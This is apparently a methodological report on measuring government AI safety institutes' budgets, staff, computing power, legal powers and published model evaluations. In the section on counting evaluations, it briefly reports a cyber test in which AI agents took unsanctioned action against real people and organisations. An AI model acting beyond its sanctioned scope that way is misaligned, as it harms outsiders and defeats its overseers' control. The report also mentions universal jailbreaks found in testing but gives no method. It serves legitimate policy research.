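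Allocated money can differ widely from committed money, as NIST's accounts for its whole AI programme show. Congress appropriated $51 million for the programme in 2025, but NIST obligated, or legally committed, only $38.2 million. For 2026 the appropriation was $56 million and NIST expected to obligate $70 million, apparently because it could carry unspent money forward. Between the two years, appropriations grew by 10% and obligations by 83%, so the growth shown by a budget-weighted adoption curve would depend heavily on which measure the coder used.

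The choice between appropriations and obligations depends, as with dates of adoption, on whether a study is about decisions or about learning. Appropriations are better evidence of what a government decided, and accidents such as slow hiring don't affect them. Obligations are closer to what an institute could do in a given year.

The British plan is an allocation too. DSIT warns that its figures are a guide and may differ from what it spends, because it can move money between years and take it from programmes that underspend. The plan also covers only research and development budgets, so it would leave out any administrative costs that the department pays from other budgets.

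Start-up money can also distort the comparison. The AI Office's €46.5 million came from existing budgets, and CFG noted in 2024 that the scale of later funding was unknown. Entering the sum as an annual budget would put the office not far behind the British institute, while entering nothing would put it behind India. Listing it as start-up money in a separate column avoids both errors.

### Turning a pledge into an annual figure

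Canada's pledge can serve as a worked example. The total is P = C$50 million and, on CFG's account, the period is T = 5 years. The average annual budget is

b = P / T = 50 / 5 = C$10 million

CSIS equated C$50 million with about US$36 million in 2024, an exchange rate of 0.72, so the annual figure in American dollars is

10 × 0.72 = US$7.2 million

The spending period is the least certain part of the calculation. Canada's institute opened in November 2024, more than seven months into the financial year. If it spends the full C$50 million between then and the end of March 2029, a period of about 4.4 years, the average rises to C$11.4 million a year. The uncertainty is much larger for Australia, whose A$29.9 million would average about A$15 million a year over two years but about A$7.5 million over four.

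Dividing by the number of years also assumes that spending is level. This is true of the British institute, for which DSIT lists £60 million in each of four years, or £240 million in total. It is not true of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British funder of high-risk science in the same official table, which is due to receive £220 million in the first year and £400 million in the fourth. Its four-year total is £1,220 million, so the average is £305 million, which is 39% too high for the first year and 24% too low for the last. A new institute's spending is likely to grow in the same way as it hires, so averages will tend to exaggerate its early capacity.

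### Exchange rates and purchasing power

Comparing budgets across countries requires a common currency, but market exchange rates move for reasons unrelated to AI. CSIS converted pounds at $1.30 in late 2024, and the conversion in Hürriyet Daily News two years later implies a rate of about $1.34. At these rates, an unchanged budget of £60 million would appear to grow from $78 million to $80.5 million. Researchers can remove this false growth by adjusting each budget for domestic inflation and then converting all of them at the exchange rates of a single base year.

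The choice of documents affects the comparison between Britain and the United States much more than the exchange rate does. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which is consistent with the £60 million plan. If Congress granted the full $27 million request, the British institute would have only three times as much. If the British government spent the whole £120 million pledge in one year and the American centre stayed at $10 million, the ratio would be 24 to 1. All three ratios use published figures for roughly the same period.

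The type of exchange rate matters more for countries with lower wages. Purchasing power parity is the rate at which a basket of goods would cost the same in two countries. Converting at this rate usually makes budgets in poorer countries look larger than market exchange rates do, because a given sum hires more people there. But specialised chips and cloud computing have international prices, so an Indian institute gets no such discount on them.

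One solution is to convert the two kinds of spending separately:

R = s · B / p + (1 − s) · B / m

Here B is the budget in local currency, s is the share spent on local staff, p is the purchasing power rate and m is the market rate, with both rates in units of local currency per dollar. A hypothetical budget of 100 million units is worth $10 million at a market rate of 10 and $20 million at a purchasing power rate of 5. If local staff account for 32% of spending, the combined figure is $13.2 million.

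The 32% is NIST's figure for pay and benefits as a share of the increase it requested for the American centre. Most of the rest would go on contracts, equipment, communications and utilities. The figure is only a rough guide to s. Some contracts also pay for labour, which would make s higher. But AI researchers can often work abroad or for foreign companies, so an institute may have to pay close to international salaries even where ordinary wages are low, which would make s lower.

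### Which staff to count

For most purposes, the British institute should rank above the EU's AI Office in staff size, although its published headcount is lower, at over 100 compared with more than 125. The British number covers only technical staff, while the European one includes everyone in an office of six units, only one of which deals with AI safety. Many people in the other units do work that the British institute does not do, such as enforcing the EU's AI law. CSIS reported in 2024 that the safety unit would probably have about 50 people. If that forecast was roughly right, the British institute has about twice as many people on comparable work.

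"Technical" also needs a definition. NIST's request lists 34 new posts for the American centre by job title, including research scientists, evaluation scientists and specialists in offensive cybersecurity. Leaving out the programme manager, the management analyst and three support workers gives 29 technical posts. The total is so small that also leaving out three IT specialists cuts it by about a tenth, to 26.

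Counting posts can also overstate how many people are at work. NIST expects its 34 posts to provide only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year, because filling them takes time. (A full-time equivalent is a year of full-time work, whether done by one person or shared among part-timers.) NIST's AI programme as a whole had 81 positions but 67 full-time equivalents in 2025. Full-time equivalents are the better measure of capacity because no testing gets done in a post while it is empty.

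The submission gives staff numbers for the programme but no current official count for the American centre itself. Araujo and colleagues estimated that the centre had about a dozen staff in autumn 2024. Staff have since left, and the centre has lost two directors in 2026, according to ABC News. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials, who would be a quarter of a staff of twelve, to the White House. They would report there to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers.

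Such people are still part of the centre's capacity if they go on directing its tests, whoever pays them. If they work on White House business at the centre's expense, they add only to its cost. The French and German institutes raise similar problems because they draw on staff from existing organisations. A workable rule is to count the share of each person's time that goes to the institute and to record separately who employs them. A secondee who spends half the week at the institute would then count as 0.5 there and 0.5 at their home agency.

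### Owning computing power and having access to it

Computing power is the least documented of the three resources and the hardest to define. An institute may own chips, have time on a national supercomputer, rent capacity from a cloud company or use a developer's machines. An institute that uses a developer's machines sends questions to a model the developer runs, so it can carry out many tests with little hardware of its own. DSIT reports that the British institute has access agreements with the major developers. To run a large model whose weights are public, or to train a model to study how it behaves, an institute needs its own computing power or a third party's.

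The British institute's website describes its computing power as "substantial", as veda.ng noted in August 2026, but an index needs a number. The permanent secretary's statement mentions the launch of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, alongside the institute's achievements, but does not assign the institute any share of the machine. Crediting the institute with the whole supercomputer would be the same mistake as crediting South Korea's institute with the national AI budget.

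The centre's computing budget cannot be separated out in the American submission because computing costs could fall under equipment, communications and utilities, or several kinds of contract. NIST requested $1.8 million for equipment as part of the increase for the centre, but that category could also cover laboratory instruments or ordinary computers.

A better measure would be the number of chip-hours available to an institute in a year, adjusted for the speed of the chips:

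H = Σₖ nₖ · hₖ · qₖ

For each type of chip k, n is the number of chips, h is the hours the institute can use each one, and q is the chip's speed relative to a reference chip. If one institute owns 100 reference chips and can use them all year, it has 876,000 chip-hours. A second institute that owns no chips but has 5% of the time on a national machine with 5,000 reference chips has 2.19 million. An index of ownership would give the second institute a zero, although it has two and a half times as much computing time.

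An institute can lose access to machines or models it does not own. A supercomputing centre may give priority to other users, and a developer may end a voluntary agreement. An index should therefore record who controls the machines alongside the chip-hours. It should list access to developers' models in a separate column, because that access depends more on permission than on hardware.

### What could be collected every year

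Planned budgets are the easiest measure to update. For Britain, a coder could use DSIT's allocations and its annual report and accounts, which appear in the summer. For the United States, the sources are NIST's yearly budget submission and the committee reports and explanatory statements that accompany spending bills. NIST gives the centre's $11 million base in the passage that justifies the requested increase, so in a year with no such request, it could report just the total for the AI programme.

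For other countries, a search could start with the reports of the host bodies, which are Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, South Korea's electronics research institute and the organisations behind INESIA, and with the budget papers of the ministries that fund them. The European Commission's budget and staffing documents should cover the AI Office. Canada and Australia publish departmental spending plans each year, and the figure for India's programme came from its parliamentary record. Searching these documents would allow many of the unchecked cells to be filled with numbers, or with "not published" or "not separable" where the search supports it.

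Figures for committed or actual spending will be available later than planned budgets, and for fewer institutes. NIST publishes obligations for its AI programme but not for the centre. An index could use planned budgets for its latest year and replace them with spending once the accounts appear, as long as it marks which cells have changed.

Staff numbers in full-time equivalents are a reasonable second measure, because public bodies commonly report them. Technical headcount is more informative but reported less consistently. Britain gives only a rounded minimum, "over 100", which could remain true for years while the institute grows or shrinks. A coder could use job titles to apply one definition of technical staff to every institute, but NIST lists titles only for posts it wants to add. Until institutes publish staff by type of work, an index should include total staff and technical staff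 as separate measures and mark any case where one is used to fill a gap in the other.

Public data on computing power are not yet good enough for an annual series. Operators of national supercomputers could publish the time they allot to each institute, and finance departments could list cloud computing separately from other contracts. Otherwise, whoever compiles an index would have to ask every institute the same question, such as how many chip-hours it was able to use in the last financial year, and publish the refusals along with the answers.

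## What the law lets each institute do

An institute's money, staff and chips determine how much testing it can do, but the law determines whether a developer has to allow the testing and what can follow if a model does badly. Statutes are public, so a coder can find an institute's legal powers more easily than its chip-hours. It is harder to turn the legal text into a number that two coders working separately would both reach.

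### A scale from 0 to 4

Each institute receives the number of the highest step it meets.

- *0, no legal basis of its own.* A minister, department or agency created the body by an executive decision, and no statute names it or requires the government to have one.
- *1, statutory mandate.* A statute names the body, or provides for a body of its kind, and lists at least one task in testing or safety research.
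- *2, power to demand information.* A developer breaks the law by refusing to hand over documents about a model.
- *3, power to require access.* A developer breaks the law by refusing to let the institute test a model.
- *4, power to restrict or fine.* The institute can limit or withdraw a model, or fine its developer for breaking a safety duty.

Coders would still disagree without some further rules. A fine for ignoring a document request is part of what makes the request compulsory, so it counts toward step 2, not step 4. A line in a spending bill does not count as a mandate, because it only gives an institute money. The host's statute counts only if it provides for the institute, since almost every public agency has a founding law. A promised bill does not count until it becomes law and the relevant article applies.

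The most important rule is that an institute counts as holding a power if the law gives that power to the institute by name, or gives it to the parent body and requires the parent to act through the institute. Powers that belong to any other regulator or ministry go in a separate column.

For every score, the coder should record the legal article, the date from which it applies, who holds the power, which companies it binds and the consequence of refusing. Two coders who disagree on a score can then see which entry they disagree on. The coder should also mark any missing step, since a body may be able to fine a developer without being able to test its models. The numbers only rank powers, so step 4 is not twice as much power as step 2. How much weight powers should receive is a matter for the aggregation rule.

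### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include those behind chatbots. The duties took effect in August 2025. However, the European Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

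Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, which closely match the top three steps of the scale.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over technical documentation and other information. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to judge compliance when that information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. For the evaluation, the Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

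All three articles use the word "request", which a hurried coder could read as voluntary. Article 101 removes the doubt, because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The maximum, which WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) also reports, is

F = max(€15 million, 0.03 × T)

where T is the provider's worldwide annual turnover. The percentage takes over once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

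The AI Office reaches step 4 because of the rule about holders above. Article 92 names the office as the body that evaluates models, but the powers to demand information and access, impose restrictions and issue fines formally belong to the Commission. Article 88 requires the Commission to entrust these enforcement tasks to the office, which is part of the Commission's own staff. A coder who counted only the powers given to the office by name would place it at step 1, because the office could run an evaluation but could not itself compel anyone to take part.

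The Commission created the office by its own decision in January 2024, which is step 0. The AI Act's governance chapter, which provides for the office, applied from 2 August 2025, and the enforcement articles applied a year later. A yearly series from 2024 would read 0, 1, 4, although much the same organisation existed throughout. The new powers also do not yet apply equally to every model, since providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

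### Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea

The British institute is at step 0 because no statute provides for it. The government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the developers of the most powerful models, but this does not change the score. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from online services and fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Those powers concern illegal content and harm to children on the services the Act covers, and Ofcom could not use them to make a developer submit a new model for tests of whether it could help someone build a weapon.

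The American centre is also at step 0, though its host, NIST, has a long-standing statute and a legal duty to work on AI standards. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current mandate includes making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and helping industry write voluntary standards. The mandate includes no power to compel anyone. It also covers representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, so the centre has a mandate to resist some of what another member of the international network might do with its powers.

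The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave the leading role in a new testing scheme to agencies other than NIST. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough in cyberattack and defence to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then offer the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The Treasury and the agencies for signals intelligence and cybersecurity design the scheme and consult NIST, among others. Under the order, the section that creates the scheme cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

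Companies agreed to the resulting framework in August, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. Any role for the centre in that framework should therefore be coded "not published".

Japan's institute is also at step 0, and the country's AI Promotion Act of 2025 does not name it. The Act is a good test of the scale because it obliges companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures. It also has the government investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and give companies guidance, but it sets no penalty for companies that do not comply. A coder who looked only for words of obligation, and not for a consequence, could put the Japanese government at step 2.

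South Korea is the only one of these four countries whose institute is provided for by statute. Article 12 of its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows the science minister to operate an AI safety research institute and describes its work. The article doesn't require the minister to run one, so a minister could apparently close the institute without breaking the law. The institute still meets the step 1 definition because the statute provides for it and gives it safety tasks.

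The minister has much more power than the institute. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce risks and report the results to the ministry. Under Article 40, the minister can demand documents, send officials to inspect a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. A company that ignores such an order can be fined up to ₩30 million (about $20,000), though the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The Act does not clearly provide for compulsory testing of a model, so the ministry appears to have powers at steps 2 and 4 but not at step 3. The top step is also coarse, because it covers both the Korean fine, which a developer could treat as a small business expense, and the European one, which it could not.

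| Jurisdiction | Legal basis of the institute | Institute's step | Powers of other bodies | Access by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, Articles 64, 88, 91–93 and 101 | 4, since 2 August 2026 | Commission takes the formal decisions | Unchecked |
| United Kingdom | None of its own | 0 | Ofcom can demand information and fine online services | Yes, with major developers |
| United States | None of its own | 0 | National Security Agency decides which models are covered; access is voluntary | Yes, with at least five developers |
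| Japan | None of its own | 0 | Government can investigate and advise, without penalties | Unchecked |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | 1 | Science minister can demand documents, order corrections and fine | Unchecked |

An institute and its government can therefore have very different scores. An index of institutes should use the institute's own step. A study of how strictly countries regulate AI would also need the column of powers held elsewhere, but adding those powers to the institute's score would credit the Korean institute with inspections it cannot order.

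### The American commitments of September 2026

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House. The document is titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

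The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By the end of January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, but no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work.

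None of these five commitments involves giving anything to the American institute. The companies choose their own auditors and report to their own boards. They agreed on the dates with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

The centre could still have a role in practice. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, attended the meeting that produced the deadlines. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director about six months earlier to help manage the centre. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also adopted a charter in October, which a coder should check for any duties given to the centre. On the published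 commitments alone, the accord adds nothing to the centre's score. Even a formal role in checking those commitments would leave the centre at step 0 as long as the companies were free to withdraw.

### Access by agreement

Institutes with no power to demand access have often obtained it anyway. The American centre signed its first agreements in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the two older agreements were continuing on renegotiated terms.

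According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened or removed safeguards, which lets testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse. These agreements also support testing in classified settings.

A body at step 0 can therefore do in practice much of what step 3 provides for in law. It should still stay at step 0, because it has no remedy if a developer ends an agreement, delays a test or offers a weaker version of the model. A developer that did the same to the AI Office could be fined. The separate column for access to developers' models should give the number of developers, whether testing comes before or after release, whether testers receive models without safeguards, and when someone last confirmed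 the arrangement.

The line between voluntary and compulsory is less sharp than the scale suggests. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the American scheme of June 2026 may prove close to mandatory, because a company that stays out risks its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds. Araujo and colleagues similarly thought that being part of a government probably helped the first institutes negotiate access, since companies that refused risked stronger enforcement. Both arguments are plausible, but this kind of pressure leaves little trace in documents and coders would have to guess its strength, so the scale should record whether refusal is lawful.

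### Whether powers belong in a capacity score

One argument for including legal powers in the index is that a score based only on money and staff would not reflect what each institute can do after a bad result. If the British or American institute finds that a model gives dangerous help to someone building a weapon, it can tell the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer decides what to do unless another authority can step in. The AI Office can take the same finding and begin the process that leads to a restriction.

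Lori Trahan, a member of the US House of Representatives quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, wants the law to require the largest companies to publish safety frameworks and submit to outside audits, and wants regulators to have the power to enforce those requirements. She does not propose that the government test every model itself. Her plan would keep testing separate from enforcement, and it could make an American institute's findings matter more without moving the institute up the scale.

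One argument against including legal powers in the index is that the first institutes were deliberately designed without them. Araujo and colleagues argue that the British, American and Japanese institutes benefited from being small, expert and free of complicated procedures. Regulatory powers would have brought more bureaucracy and drawn them into political disputes over an economically important industry. A developer may also be more willing to share an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, with testers who cannot use the results to punish it. On this view, an index that subtracts points for a lack of legal powers would penalise institutes for a choice that made them better at testing.

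The record supports part of this argument. More than 40 evaluations show that a body without powers can get access. They do not show that it got more access than a body with powers would have, because no institute on the scale had powers until August 2026. The argument is also weaker if companies cooperated partly to avoid regulation, as Araujo and colleagues suggest, because voluntary access would then depend on somebody's power to regulate. A useful test would be whether the same developers give the AI Office and the British institute similar versions of the same models at similar times, but four months of enforcement is too short a period for that.

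Studies of policy diffusion have a further reason to score powers separately from capacity, because later governments may have copied the British institute's lack of powers along with the rest of its model. An index that counts powers as part of capacity would then lower an institute's score for following that model closely. It is best to publish the legal step beside the capacity score and to calculate the combined index both with and without it. Readers who care whether findings bind developers can use the version that includes the legal step, and readers who care about technical testing can use the other.

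### Formal and actual independence

Political scientists have faced a similar coding problem with independent regulators, such as those for electricity and telecommunications. Fabrizio Gilardi, whose survey of policy diffusion is the source of the spatial lag, also built an index of how far the law protects a regulator from politicians. He adapted it from a 1992 index of central bank independence by Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti.

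Both indices break a statute into narrow questions with fixed answers. In the central bank index, for example, a governor's legal term of more than eight years scores 1, a term of five years scores 0.5 and a term of less than four years scores 0. The coder does not have to decide whether a bank "seems independent". Gilardi's questions fall into five groups: the agency's head, its management board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its regulatory powers. The index averages the answers within each group and then averages the groups:

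I = (1/5) · Σ_d [ (1/n_d) · Σ_q x_dq ]

Here x_dq is the score for question q in group d, and n_d is the number of questions in that group. Suppose the group on the agency's head has six questions. If a new law removes the head's fixed term and the score for that question falls from 1 to 0, the group's average falls by one-sixth and the index by one-thirtieth, or about 0.03. The index changes only slightly, even though the new law could let a minister dismiss the head at will.

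Independence is separate from power over companies, though regulatory powers form one of Gilardi's five groups. The AI Office has strong powers over developers but little formal independence, because it is part of the Commission. A research institute with a guaranteed budget and a director whom ministers could not remove would have strong formal independence but little power over developers.

Researchers have disagreed about how well indices of formal independence predict behaviour. In 2007, Martino Maggetti compared the formal independence of regulators in Western Europe with their actual independence from politicians, and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. But in 2013, Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found that formal independence was an important influence on actual independence, along with the strength of the rule of law and the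 number of political actors who could block a change. Cukierman and colleagues had found that central banks' legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often governments replaced the bank's governor was a better guide.

ABC News reports that the American centre's director was hired and dismissed within days in April 2026, that the next one resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. These changes in leadership and reporting did not require a change in the law, so the centre's legal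 score would be 0 before and after them.

The central bank research suggests an easy addition to the index: how often an institute's director changes. A bank whose governors each served five years would have a turnover rate of 0.2 a year. One year is too short to establish a rate for the American centre, and directors leave for many reasons. But coders can find the dates in public announcements and record them without judging anyone's independence.

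## Counting published evaluations

An institute's published evaluations are the best public evidence of what it does with its budget, staff and legal powers, but they are hard to count. The AI Security Institute's blog listed 97 posts between February 2024 and 26 October 2026. Only nine have a title or summary that names an AI model the institute had tested. Others announce grants, software or partnerships, and one explains why the chief scientist joined. Two posts, including one of the nine, are about a routine cyber test in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, so counting every post would raise the institute's score because of this accident.

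### What counts as one evaluation

A workable unit is a public document that reports new results from an institute's own planned tests of at least one AI model and names that model in the title or summary. The naming rule excludes some serious work. For example, the British institute ran seven language models through simulated attacks on two computer networks but did not name any of them in its summary. However, the rule lets a second coder repeat the count in an afternoon and get the same answer.

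Two versions of the same results count once, and the date should be the day of publication. The American institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published its tests of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as both a web summary and a 21-page report. CAISI (2026) finished the assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), has 8 July on its cover but includes a stock market value from 17 July, so the cover date isn't a reliable guide even to when the text was finished.

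Models tested only for comparison do not count. The GLM-5.2 report also gives scores for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and including them would count one report as five.

Three other kinds of output need separate columns. One is the findings that institutes sometimes contribute to a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. These findings come from real testing, but the developer decides what to publish. A contribution should count as an evaluation only if the card names the institute and gives its results, and the entry should be marked as published by the developer. If the institute also publishes a report on the same tests, the two should count as one evaluation.

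A testing guide contains advice but no results. Japan's institute has revised its main guide at least twice, in March 2025 and July 2026, according to AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026). An index should count each guide only once, regardless of how many editions it has, so that an institute can't raise its score by revising a guide.

Software is the hardest output to compare with a report. The British institute's blog announces at least seven releases of tools or code for evaluators. The best known is Inspect, a free framework for running tests. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, it used an agent built into Inspect. A count of reports gives the United States a point for that evaluation but gives Britain nothing for the software. It would be better to list tools separately and record which other institutes use them.

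### Counts by institute

The table applies the naming rule to reports up to 26 October 2026 for Britain and early December for the United States. It leaves out system cards, which probably lowers the British and American figures most, because those institutes have agreements with the major developers. "Unchecked" means, as before, that a coder still has to search the institute's publications. The shared-credit column divides each joint test between the institutes that ran it.

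| Jurisdiction | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total | With shared credit | Other published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | Research papers, at least seven software releases, a report on trends |
| United States | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6.5 | Guidance on evaluation, statistics and incident response |
| Japan | Unchecked | Unchecked | 2 | At least 2 | At least 2 | Testing guide, annual report |
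| Singapore | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Led a network test in ten languages; essay on testing whole AI systems |
| Canada | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Essay on what evaluators should disclose |
| France | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Essay on priorities when resources are short |
| South Korea | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
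| European Union | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Australia | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Agreement with Britain to share research findings |
| India | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |

The British total is eight. It excludes the post that names Claude Mythos 5, which is about the investigation of the cyber-test accident and does not report a planned evaluation. The first two evaluations are tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both conducted jointly with the American institute in late 2024. A report on three Claude models followed in November 2025. The 2026 reports cover Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, two Chinese models in a single post, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. Several blog entries have no date, so a coder has to find it in other sources, such as Digital Today, which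 dates the GPT-5.5 report to 30 April.

The eight American evaluations include the same two joint tests from 2024. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers several models from 2025, and CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025. The 2026 reports cover DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

A blogger at veda.ng found no published series of evaluations for India as of August 2026 but did not say how they searched, so the cells stay unchecked. The essays from Singapore, Canada and France, which the AI Security Institute listed in July 2026, show that those institutes contribute to the science of testing. The essays do not report results, so none adds to the count.

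### Sharing credit for joint tests

Kimi K3 appears on both the British and the American lists, so adding the totals would count one test twice. A simple remedy is to give each evaluation a total credit of 1 and divide it among the institutes that ran it:

Eᵢ = Σᵣ sᵢᵣ, where Σᵢ sᵢᵣ = 1 for every report r

Here sᵢᵣ is institute i's share of report r. The shares are equal unless the report explains who did what.

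UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published the Kimi K3 results under a joint name on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI released the model. The two institutes tested it on 41 tasks that involved writing code to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Each institute gets 0.5 because the text does not divide the work. The charts on the American page are credited to CAISI, but making the charts does not mean it ran more of the tests.

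With three joint tests, each institute's total falls from 8 to 6.5. The British, American and Japanese totals then add up to 15, the number of separate reports, instead of 18.

Credit for tests by the whole international network is harder to divide. Three of the ten members, including the United States, led the first test. An equal split would give Kenya, which did not lead, the same tenth as the United States. Giving the three leaders a third each and listing the others as participants without credit is more accurate, although it undervalues members that supplied translators or checked results. The table leaves out the network's tests because counting them would mostly reward membership.

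Dividing credit for a joint test equally can undercount an institute's work, because the institute may put as much work into a joint test as into one of its own. A study of how often institutes work together should use the undivided totals.

### Tests that the count misses

Most testing never appears in a report of this kind. The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, when five of the reports in the table were public, so at most one evaluation in eight had led to a published report on a named model. The share may be even lower, because NIST gave the total while describing its agreements with developers. If the total covers only tests under those agreements, only the two reports from 2024 count as published.

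British figures show a similar gap. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote that the institute he directs had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, but by then its blog had named five of them in titles or summaries. DSIT gave the same "more than 30" in July 2026, so the figure is a minimum and cannot be used to measure growth. It also cannot be compared with the American total, because it counts models rather than evaluations, and an institute can evaluate one model several times.

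Some results stay private because publishing them in full would help attackers. Beaumont reports that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards on many different requests. A government factsheet on UK AISI's trends report says the institute gives its findings to developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards. The public may benefit from such tests, but a count of published evaluations would miss them. Other results come out late. When the AI Security Institute compared Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best closed ones in July 2026, it cited internal tests from the year before.

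Developers' consent probably affects which results are published. All five reports that the American centre published on its own concern Chinese open-weight models. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and tested it on rented servers, so it needed nobody's permission. It can test an unreleased American model only if the developer supplies it, and a developer that dislikes the publicity can cooperate less next time. NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements mentions information-sharing but contains no commitment to publish results.

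Consent cannot be the whole explanation, though. NIST's mandate for the centre includes evaluating "adversary" systems, so the centre had reason to choose Chinese models regardless of consent. Six of the eight British reports are about closed American models, which suggests that developers will often agree to publication.

Coders can also miss evaluations because of language. Both of Japan's reports are in Japanese, and so is 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), which describes them. A coder who searched only in English could easily have given Japan a zero. The same could happen with South Korea and France, so an index needs coders who can read each institute's own site.

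Finally, many small reports score higher than one large one under a simple count. The GLM-5.2 report covers overall capability, hacking skill, resistance to hijacking and safeguards. CAISI could have published it as four reports and scored 4. The British trends report draws on two years of tests but would add at most 1. A small report can also be cheap. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute's main run of GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679 in model usage, excluding staff time, and took about 74 hours.

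### Grading reports by depth

A graded count gives more credit to reports that contain more evidence. One version uses four yes-or-no questions, each worth a quarter of a point:

- Does the report name the exact model?
- Does it include at least one test that the institute built or that is not public?
- Does it disclose the methods well enough for another evaluator to repeat the public parts?
- Did the testing take place before the model's release?

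The institute's graded total is then

Dᵢ = Σᵣ sᵢᵣ · gᵣ

where gᵣ is the report's grade, from 0 to 1.

The question about original tests is there because developers may have trained a model on public ones. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's selection, which included two non-public sets of tasks, it performed like a model released eight months earlier. An institute that only repeated the public tests could have missed most of that eight-month gap.

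Five reports from 2026 show how grading changes the totals.

| Report | Institute | Named model | Original or private test | Methods disclosed | Before release | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 May | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.75 |
| GLM-5.2, 17 July | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.75 |
| Kimi K3, 23 July | United Kingdom and United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.75 |
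| GLM-5.2 and two Claude models, 2 October | Japan | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0.50 |
| GLM-5.3, 30 October | Japan | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0.50 |

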